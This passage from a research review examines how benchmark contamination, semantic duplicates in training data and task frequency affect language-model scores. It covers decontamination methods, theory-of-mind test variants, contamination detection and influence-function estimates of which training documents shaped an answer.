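Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The MBPP result is more secure, because the closest match was already a duplicate for about 90% of its problems. That was true for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, and the other duplicates were found further down the list of matches. With as many as 500 candidates per problem, even a low error rate by the judge could produce false duplicates for many problems, although the second check should have removed some of them. The second judge could also accept a training item for CodeForces that gave the insight for only a major part of the problem, which is a generous standard.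 However, the search covered just 1% of the pretraining text, and the full corpus presumably contains many more duplicates, so the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

They then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicate pairs they had found. No single method removed more than about 6.5% of them.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
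| GPT-4's search for shared 50-character strings | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram check | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Developers probably should not want to remove all of these items. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a corpus without it would be a worse introduction to programming. For tasks this common, there is no clear line between contamination and ordinary teaching material. The MBPP result mainly shows that a high score on that test can't establish that a model is able to solve unfamiliar problems.

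The search also found exact copies. ZebraLogic is a test of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who owns what. At least 49.5% of its problems appeared verbatim, with their solutions, in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team, which had reported a ZebraLogic score, has since fixed the error. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. But the model still got about two-thirds of the puzzles wrong, so it must have failed some of the copied ones even after training on them.

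### What training on duplicates does to a score

To measure the effect of duplicates directly, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half. They gave the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct extra training on duplicates of the questions in one half, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related test as a control. They call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to the other half of the same test but not to related tests.

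The researchers used only the 250 murder mysteries from the third test, MuSR. Each mystery was built from an outline of clues. To make semantic duplicates of a mystery, they kept the reasoning that identifies the murderer and generated a new story around it. In some versions, they also changed other details of the outline.

| Test and score before training | Extra training on | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control test, before and after |
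|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66% | Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28%, 28% |
| MuSR, 66% | Semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28%, 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic, 37% | Exact copies | 48% | 43% | 50%, 50% |
| ZebraLogic, 37% | Semantic duplicates | 28–39% | 28–37% | 50%, 49–51% |
| MBPP, 46% | Exact copies | 63% | 49% | 55%, 49% |
| MBPP, 46% | Semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 55%, 67% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries without duplicates as on those with them. Memorizing who the murderer was can't explain the improvement on mysteries without duplicates, so the model must have learned something about solving mysteries of this type. This is either the third explanation of the leaflet problem, familiarity with a type of test, or the fourth, a learned procedure.

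It is less clear that the duplicates mattered because they were duplicates. For the untouched half of MuSR, they were practice on similar mysteries. Training on new mysteries that duplicated no test item might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't include this. The researchers did train on the items in Olmo's data that were closest to MuSR without being duplicates, and accuracy barely changed. But they had found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in that data, so this comparison only rules out an effect of loosely related text.

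The evidence that the gains were shallow is also weak. The control for MuSR was another set of detective puzzles, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard might not show a real improvement. The control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. MBPP had the most suitable control, a second collection of short programming problems called HumanEval. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, so the model seems to have learned something more general about programming.

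The effects also varied between tests. Altered ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. Many puzzles in the "other half" were not new to the model either, because about half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo 3's training data.

In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to match the duplication rate in real training data. Among the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates, which gives about four duplicates of a given problem per 10,000 training items (0.001 × 0.4). They made four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR mysteries and put these 500 items into a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples. They trained three models on this mixture and compared them with models trained on ordinary examples alone.

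After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the mixture scored 13 to 17 points higher than the comparison models on mysteries with duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on those without. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on mysteries without duplicates arose because the comparison model fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The researchers also measured the duplication rate for common programming exercises and applied it to murder mysteries, which they did not find in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows that four duplicates per question can be enough to affect scores, but it doesn't measure how much duplicates have inflated the score of any released model.

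### Whether newly written tests solve the problem

The dispute over theory of mind in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shows why writing new test questions may not be enough when the old ones are in the corpus. Much of the dispute concerned variants of the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally will look in the basket.

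Bubeck and colleagues wrote new cases for the 2023 study of GPT-4 that Rogers and Luccioni questioned, but a case that changed only the names and objects in the original test would keep its plot. The models had certainly learned that test. *ToMBench* (2024) found that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could produce text that closely matched it.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) instead changed the plots of stories that the psychologist Michal Kosinski had used to argue that GPT-3.5 could solve such tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In another story, Mark moves a cat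 from a basket to a box while John is out. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Ullman argued that a few such failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized a table rather than learned to multiply. The analogy is fair only if the altered story tests the same ability as the original. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often failed because they missed the common-sense inference that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that can keep track of beliefs could still make that mistake.

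*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the plot was familiar. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 gave perfect answers about generated stories with the same five events as the Sally–Anne test, but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. The researchers also checked generated stories against C4, a large collection of web text, and found no shared five-word sequences, so the text was new by that measure even when the plot was decades old. The random stories may have been harder for other reasons, so we can't attribute the whole gap to familiarity.

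The original test is no more informative with newer models. GPT-5 answered every Sally–Anne question correctly in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), but the paper warns that the test's fame might explain the result, even though two of the three stories were modified.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of false beliefs that covered 41 open-weight models. It used 192 short passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The first character sees the move in only half of the passages. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations after words such as "John thinks the book is in the". A model that had learned only the Sally–Anne pattern would always choose the first location and score 50%.

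Fourteen of the 41 models reliably adjusted their predictions to what the character knew. The average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy tended to rise by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The study excluded the leading closed models, so its results provide little information about what those models can do.

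Members of the same team wrote the passages for a 2023 study, and most of the 41 models came out later, so the passages could have entered those models' training data. Anyone could check this for Olmo 2 and Pythia, the open-data models in the sample. Training on the passages would be more likely to raise scores than to lower them, so the weak results are more trustworthy here than the strong ones.

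A new exam can still contain questions similar to old ones. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions within days of the event, before developers could train on the problems. They then searched online for earlier versions with an AI research tool, and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME and 1 of the 30 in HMMT, a competition organized by university students. Most were among the easier problems, and the researchers judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

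*First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, was prepared under stricter precautions. Each problem's author was asked not to discuss the problem with any AI system before release, except in a controlled environment where the provider retains no data. The author also had to describe in advance what was novel about the argument. The first rule guards against leaks of the problem. The second addresses the difficulty with the AIME, but it relies on the author's knowledge of the literature.

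### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so they look for signs in a model's behavior that it has seen the test questions. One method is to hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models this way on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden text. A model that has never seen the question has little basis for guessing the exact wording of a wrong answer, but on average the models reproduced it 14% of the time.

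Some of those successes may have been good guesses, since wrong options often follow a pattern. If the other three are "only A", "only B" and "neither", the fourth is easy to guess. Guessing is a bigger problem in the second task, where Reddy and Karmakar hid one word of the question. The models restored the word 47% of the time. The researchers treated the chance of guessing it as practically zero, but language models learn to predict words from context, and a person who had never seen the question would often succeed too. The headline result, that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization, is therefore hard to interpret. It would be easier to interpret if the researchers had also set the same tasks with newly written questions.

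DeepSeek-R1 never restored a hidden option or word exactly, and it answered only 29% of a smaller set of questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An error in how Reddy and Karmakar collected its answers seems more likely to explain these results than the unusual, distributed form of memory they propose.

Longer and more specific passages give better evidence, because they are harder to guess. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which models repair real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that, for certain tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's repair or exact details of the problem description. This is strong evidence that the models trained on those tasks. The MuSR experiments suggest that models can benefit from training items without memorizing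 the answers, so failure to reproduce a task's details is only weak evidence that a model did not train on it.

OpenAI found another sign of contamination in faulty tests. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. A model that passes such a test may have seen the original fix, and OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed. Contamination and faulty tests therefore both distorted the scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

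Researchers can also reword the questions and see whether scores fall. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions in two ways. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when only the wording changed, and to 54.5% when the questions also described key terms indirectly instead of naming them. Results varied widely between models, with Qwen3-235B losing 14 points on the reworded questions and GPT-4o, which had written them, gaining 9. With so few questions, differences of a few points may be noise. The paper's tables also give two different figures for the average drop on the indirect versions, 7.0 and 11.5 points.

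A model's score can fall on reworded questions even without contamination, because rewriting can introduce mistakes and an indirect description adds a step to the problem. A steady score doesn't rule out contamination. Training on semantic duplicates of MuSR helped Olmo 3 with the original mysteries, so a model trained on the originals might do equally well on reworded ones.

A third approach compares a model's scores on questions published before and after it was trained. Balunovic and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME. They used human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty, assuming that a model should match the same percentile of people in both years. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than this predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better. The discrepancies were much smaller on the less well-known HMMT.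 This is good evidence that the older AIME scores were inflated, though the comparison can't distinguish memorized answers from practice on close variants.

More recent results are more favourable to the models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MathArena project stopped using competition problems, partly because models could solve nearly all of them. It now draws questions from new research papers, usually every month, and tests the models without internet access. The team reports that a model's scores on question sets from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.4% of the October 2026 questions correctly. It is unlikely to have scored that high on such recent work by recalling the source papers, unless similar results had appeared earlier. The team checks for novelty, which reduces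 that risk but does not remove it.

Dates are an imperfect guide to what a model was trained on. Developers don't always disclose a model's knowledge cutoff, and they may update a model after its release. Exam questions may also circulate before the exam's official date. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on science olympiads, therefore warns that a release date before the exam does not by itself prove that the questions were not in the training data.

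A comparison of dates also cannot detect familiarity with a type of question, because that familiarity helps equally with old and new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues demonstrated the effect of such practice. They used their question-writing procedure on older papers to produce almost 6,000 questions, then trained a small model on a larger model's answers to them. On later questions, the small model's score rose by 2.8 points for problems with a definite answer and by 10.6 points for judging whether a mathematical claim was true.

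## Comparing accuracy with how often the data covers a case

A model may do well on a type of problem because it learned from many similar ones, even if its training data never included the test questions. To check for this, researchers count how often the training data covers each case of a task, then compare the counts with the model's accuracy on that case. A model that has learned a general rule should do about equally well on common and rare cases.

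To work out 24 × 18, for example, a pupil might add 20 × 18 = 360 and 4 × 18 = 72 to get 432. The same method gives 23 × 18 = 360 + 54 = 414. People write "24" more often than "23", which makes no difference to this method but would matter a great deal to a pupil who had only memorized the products they saw most often.

### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, made this comparison for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and asked GPT-J to multiply it by the numbers from 1 to 50, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for the rarer 23, although even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times.

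They summarized such differences as a performance gap, the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of cases minus the average on the least frequent tenth. For the time conversions, they counted how often the number appeared within five words of the unit.

| Task | Solved examples in prompt | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
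| Years to months | 16 | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100% | 0 points |
| Minutes to seconds | 0 | 1.3% | 0 points |

OpenAI searched the training data for GPT-3's addition problems only as whole sums, so it could not have found this pattern. Razeghi and colleagues found a large accuracy gap by counting how often single numbers appeared. For multiplication, the gap grew to 89.9 points when they counted how often the first number and the correct answer appeared close together.

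But common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easy. A common product may also be a single token, while a rarer one takes two, either of which the model can get wrong. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore reflect difficulty rather than how often the numbers appear in the training data. The comparison of 24 with 23 is more convincing because the numbers are almost the same size, but it is only one pair. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim.

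### Rare facts

Facts are different, because a model can't use a rule to work out where Dante was born. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied the "long tail" of facts that few documents mention. They counted the training documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. As the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model with open training data, rose from 25% to over 55%.

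The counts were rough. When the researchers read 300 of the matching documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. To check whether questions about rare facts were simply harder, the researchers looked at how well people answered them. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. However, they could read a background text, so their success shows that the questions were easy to understand, not that the facts were easy to remember.

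Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents contributed to the higher scores.

They estimated from BLOOM's results that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare knowledge, even though larger models do better on average. Such failures are weak evidence about a model's ability to reason.

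### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, controlled for difficulty by comparing versions of a task that require the same kind of work but differ in how common they are. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". The three most common shifts in C4 were 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 1, the obvious choice for a textbook example. The researchers searched C4 because GPT-4's training data is secret.

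GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Someone who had learned the general method from the first two ciphers should have managed the third. The other tasks showed similar differences:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | Use first letters | 76% | Use second letters | 3% |
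| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 × *x* + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 × *x* + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

In C4, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned at similar rates. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% and 80% accuracy in the two directions, so reversing an order is not hard in itself. Tokenization probably doesn't explain the failures on letter tasks either, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words.

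GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a more probable sentence. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with unusual words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the correct answer is "the cat sat on the map", and a model has partly decoded the letters, which fit that sentence five times as well as "the cat sat on the mat". If the second sentence is 100 times as likely to occur in text, the combined odds favour it by 20 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer. A model that decoded the letters with certainty would not make this mistake.

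McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare cases are harder for these models, not impossible. In most of their tests, they had the models answer without first writing out any reasoning.

### A general rule applied with mistakes

A model may use a general method as well as memory, even when a large frequency effect makes it look as if it has only memorized the common cases. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found evidence of both when they had GPT-4 decode shift ciphers one letter at a time and write down each step. The test used all 25 shifts and seven-letter strings that were always two tokens long, which kept the effect of tokenization constant.

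Moving each letter back *n* places or forward 26 − *n* places undoes a shift of *n*, so the shorter route takes min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps per letter. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time. A seven-letter string with a shift of 3 takes 21 steps, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.99²¹, or 81%. A shift of 12 takes 84 steps, which lowers the chance to 43%, while a shift of 25 takes only 7 steps, for a chance of 93%. A shift of 13 is the hardest, with 91 steps and a 40% chance.

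GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts, which suggests that it was applying a general method with occasional mistakes. But its accuracy also jumped at 13, which is the hardest shift but the most common one in text. In a statistical model that included all the factors, the frequency of the shift, the number of steps and the probability of the answer were each associated with accuracy.

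GPT-4 may also have recognized some words encoded with the familiar shift of 13 without needing the written steps. For common words with that shift, it made an error in the steps but still gave the correct final word in 55 of 100 cases, compared with 34 for a shift of 4.

### Reasoning models and other recent results

Training models to reason before they answer has made their accuracy depend much less on how common a task is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their tests on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It scored 100% when forming words from first letters and 99.9% when using second letters.

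Some of the effect returned on harder tasks. On lists of words that all began with "i", o1 was clearly better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens for second letters, the rare version, than for first letters, even though accuracy was nearly the same. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On one cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

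Counts from web text are also a less reliable guide for o1, which may have practised ciphers or sorting during reinforcement learning.

For factual recall, the effect persists in much newer models. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested whether models could retrieve information about people and other entities whose names were hidden. Reasoning models did better than models that answered directly, because they could first work out the name and write it down. But the strongest models still did better on popular entities than on less popular ones in every category. Popularity is only a stand-in for how often an entity appears in the training data, which isn't public for these models.

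A change of vocabulary can also affect accuracy for reasons that have little to do with rarity. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on logic problems fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when "left" and "right" replaced "front" and "behind", although all four words are common. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, but "yes" was correct for only half of them, so the new words seem to have triggered a bias towards "yes". The same change made Qwen3.5-27B more consistent.

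Rare words can even change what a test measures. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models could tell grammatical sentences from slightly different ungrammatical ones. For one kind of passive sentence, the average accuracy of seven base models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. For one construction with "there", it rose from 86.0% to 88.6%. According to the paper, such drops should not be treated purely as a loss of abstract grammatical knowledge. Not every verb can be made passive, for example, so a model may have learned how the passive works but seen too little of a rare verb to learn whether it can be passive.

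### Distributional memorization

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization V.s. Memorization*, instead compared the probability a model gives to an answer with a probability based on the corpus. They mainly used the Pythia models and the Pile. Their "task-gram" model, which supplies the corpus probability, works as follows:

1. Take examples of a task, such as English sentences with their Spanish translations.
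2. Pair n-grams from the input with n-grams from the output, and keep the pairs whose embeddings are similar, such as "new law" and "nueva ley".
3. Count how often the two halves of each pair occur in the same training document.
4. Use these counts to estimate how probable the correct output is, given the input.

An infini-gram search finds only unbroken runs of text, whereas these pairs can link a phrase in a question to an answer several paragraphs away. Distributional memorization is then the rank correlation, over the test examples, between the two sets of probabilities:

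Mem = ρ(*P*<sub>task-gram</sub>(*y* | *x*), *P*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*))

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the correct output, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order. Suppose the answers to four questions rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by probability in the corpus and 1, 2, 4, 3 by probability under the model. Two ranks differ by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²)/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. ρ would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly and around 0 if they were unrelated.

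| Task | Strongest correlation with the corpus | Change as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | Above 0.35 | Correlation rose |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need knowledge | Above 0.25 | Correlation fell |
| MMLU, subjects that need more reasoning | Generally weaker | Correlation fell |
| Translation into English or other European languages | Not significant | More new n-gram pairs in the output |
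| GSM8K, school word problems | Not significant | Model and corpus disagreed more about rank |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for translation and reasoning. Consistent with this, the estimated influence of individual documents on the answers rose slightly with model size for TriviaQA but fell for translation and MMLU.

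Translation scores rose with the number of relevant pairs in the Pile, but the models' probabilities for particular translations did not follow the counts. We would expect this if the models had learned a skill that carries over to new sentences. It is also compatible with memorization that short n-gram pairs don't capture.

The evidence from GSM8K is much weaker. Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters solved less than 3% of the problems, so there was hardly any mathematical ability to explain. A model's output can differ from the corpus statistics because the model reasons independently or because it can't do the task.

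*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Antoniades, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the study, emphasized model size more and concluded that small models memorize while large ones generalize. It also offered an explanation for emergent abilities. Scores stayed near chance in models below about 400 million parameters and jumped above that size, with larger jumps where the Pile contained more relevant pairs.

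The two versions' results differ on TriviaQA. In the workshop version, similarity to the corpus fell as models grew, then rose slightly for the largest, while in the later version it rose with model size. The different measures may explain this. The workshop version fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the corpus and model probabilities for text the model had generated, and measured how much of the variation the line explained. The later version compared how the corpus and the model ranked correct answers. A small model that keeps giving common but wrong answers could therefore look close to the corpus on the first measure and far from it on the second. The length of the n-grams also varied, so the type of measure may not be the whole explanation.

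Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the infini-gram version of the correlation as the Pythia models trained. On TriviaQA, the correlation peaked and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving. The later gains may still have come from memorization even though the correlation had stopped rising, because 72% of the infini-gram matches were at most four tokens long, and matches that short can miss memorized links between questions and answers.

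### Changing the word frequencies

These correlations could all have other causes, so Kim, Chung and colleagues changed the training data in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026). To measure how well a corpus's word frequencies match a test's, they used the cross-entropy −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*), where *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the test and *P*(*w*) is its share of the corpus. A lower value means a better match. If words that make up a tenth of the test became twice as common in the corpus, the value would fall by 0.1 bits.

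They ranked the documents in a web corpus by how much each one improved the match with seven tests. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 70 billion tokens drawn from the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents, or from all of them. Accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 points for each one-bit improvement in the match, while the average on four other tests showed no such trend.

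Choosing different documents therefore changed the scores, but word frequency itself may not have been the cause, because documents that share words with a science test probably also discuss the same science.

### When frequency makes no difference

Equal accuracy on common and rare cases is only weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule. GPT-J's performance gap was zero when it converted minutes to seconds without examples, but only because it got almost everything wrong. With 16 examples, it converted decades to years perfectly. It may have learned to add a zero, but memorizing every conversion would also have left no gap, and Razeghi and colleagues had chosen numbers that often appear near the word "decade" in the Pile.

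A study may also compare only common cases. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested what models could infer about invented things from linking words such as "before", and found no significant correlation between accuracy and the linking word's frequency. Linking words are generally common, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would handle rare ones.

Invented words are a better test of what a model can do with vocabulary it has never seen. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 87.1% of questions that used invented comparative terms. With invented words for directions, its accuracy on reworded problems was only 54.6%, close to guessing, even though the prompt explained how the words related to each other. The invented comparatives may have been easier because they kept a familiar sentence pattern.

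## Estimating which training documents shaped an answer

Counting how often a corpus covers a case doesn't show which documents a model learned from. Retraining the model without each document in turn would show this, but it would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of leaving out a document without retraining the model.

### From retraining to a formula

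Training searches for parameters, written θ, that give the training text a low loss. The loss on a document *z*, written *L*(*z*, θ), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its text, so better predictions mean a lower loss. For a corpus of *N* documents, the influence of one document, *z*<sub>m</sub>, follows in four steps:

1. Give the document some extra weight, ε, so that training minimizes the average loss plus ε*L*(*z*<sub>m</sub>, θ). If ε is −1/*N*, the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. If ε is 1/*N*, it adds a second copy.
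2. Let θ\*(ε) be the best parameters for a given ε, and θ\* the best parameters when ε is zero. Retraining would give θ\*(ε) exactly. The first-order approximation replaces this curve with a straight line: θ\*(ε) ≈ θ\* + ε × slope.
3. Find the slope. The gradient, ∇*L*, is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole training loss is zero. The extra weight adds ε∇*L*(*z*<sub>m</sub>, θ\*) to it, and the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. A small move Δθ changes the gradient by *H*Δθ, where *H*, the Hessian, is a table of the loss's curvature for every pair of parameters. So *H*Δθ = −ε∇*L*(*z*<sub>m</sub>, θ\*), and the slope is −*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*<sub>m</sub>, θ\*), where *H*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of *H*.
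4. Let *f*(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. Multiplying the slope by the gradient of *f*, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the influence:

*I*(*z*<sub>m</sub>) = −∇*f*(θ\*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*<sub>m</sub>, θ\*)

A document has a positive influence if learning it would move the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

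We can check the approximation on a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the loss (*z* − θ)²/2. The best θ is their average, 5. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the slope is 4. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, which should lower θ by 4/3 to about 3.7. The true new value is 3, the average of 2 and 4. The approximation gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because a third of the data is a lot to remove. The error would be negligible if we removed one number out of a million.

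Influence is much harder to compute for language models, because the Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent, which removes every entry that links one layer to another. It then describes each layer's curvature with two smaller tables, one based on the layer's inputs and one on the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each table has a million entries, while the exact version would have a trillion. A final correction re-estimates the curvature in each direction.

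The formula also assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters. In practice, developers stop training earlier, and a large network has many equally good sets of parameters. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a related matrix that never has negative curvature and added a small constant to it. The resulting score estimates how the finished model would change if we pushed it towards one document while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. It no longer estimates the result of retraining from scratch.

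### More abstract influences in larger models

Earlier researchers had applied influence functions to networks with at most 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, and usually searched at least 10 million passages from the pretraining data.

One of the questions came from GSM8K: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? For the smallest model, a highly influential passage shared the word "clips" with the question but came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up an elevator. For the largest model, two highly influential passages used the same kind of reasoning as the question. One worked out the average number of friends in a group of four girls, and the other solved a trigonometry problem.

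The researchers picked these examples from longer lists and skipped passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, so a single pair is weak evidence. A comparison across languages gives stronger evidence. The researchers took the English passages that most influenced two English answers and measured how much those passages influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the same answers. This influence was almost zero for the smallest model and grew with model size.

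Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that the models were not simply reciting a few of them. But a passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. For example, a sentence that mentions George Washington before "the first president" would contribute little to the answer to "Who was the first president?"

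### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models retrieve the answers to simple mathematical questions or work them out. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same pretraining data. Scoring all of it would have taken too much computation, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. They scored every sampled document against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model.

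Both models had to calculate the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. When asked to calculate (7 − 4) * 7, the smaller model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 * 7 = 21. Documents containing these results should be among the most influential if the model retrieved them. If it applied a procedure instead, we would expect the influential documents to do similar calculations with other numbers, and the same documents to help with many questions.

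For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%, for the answer. They counted a reasoning answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| Result | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 2 questions | None |
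| Slope questions with the procedure in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

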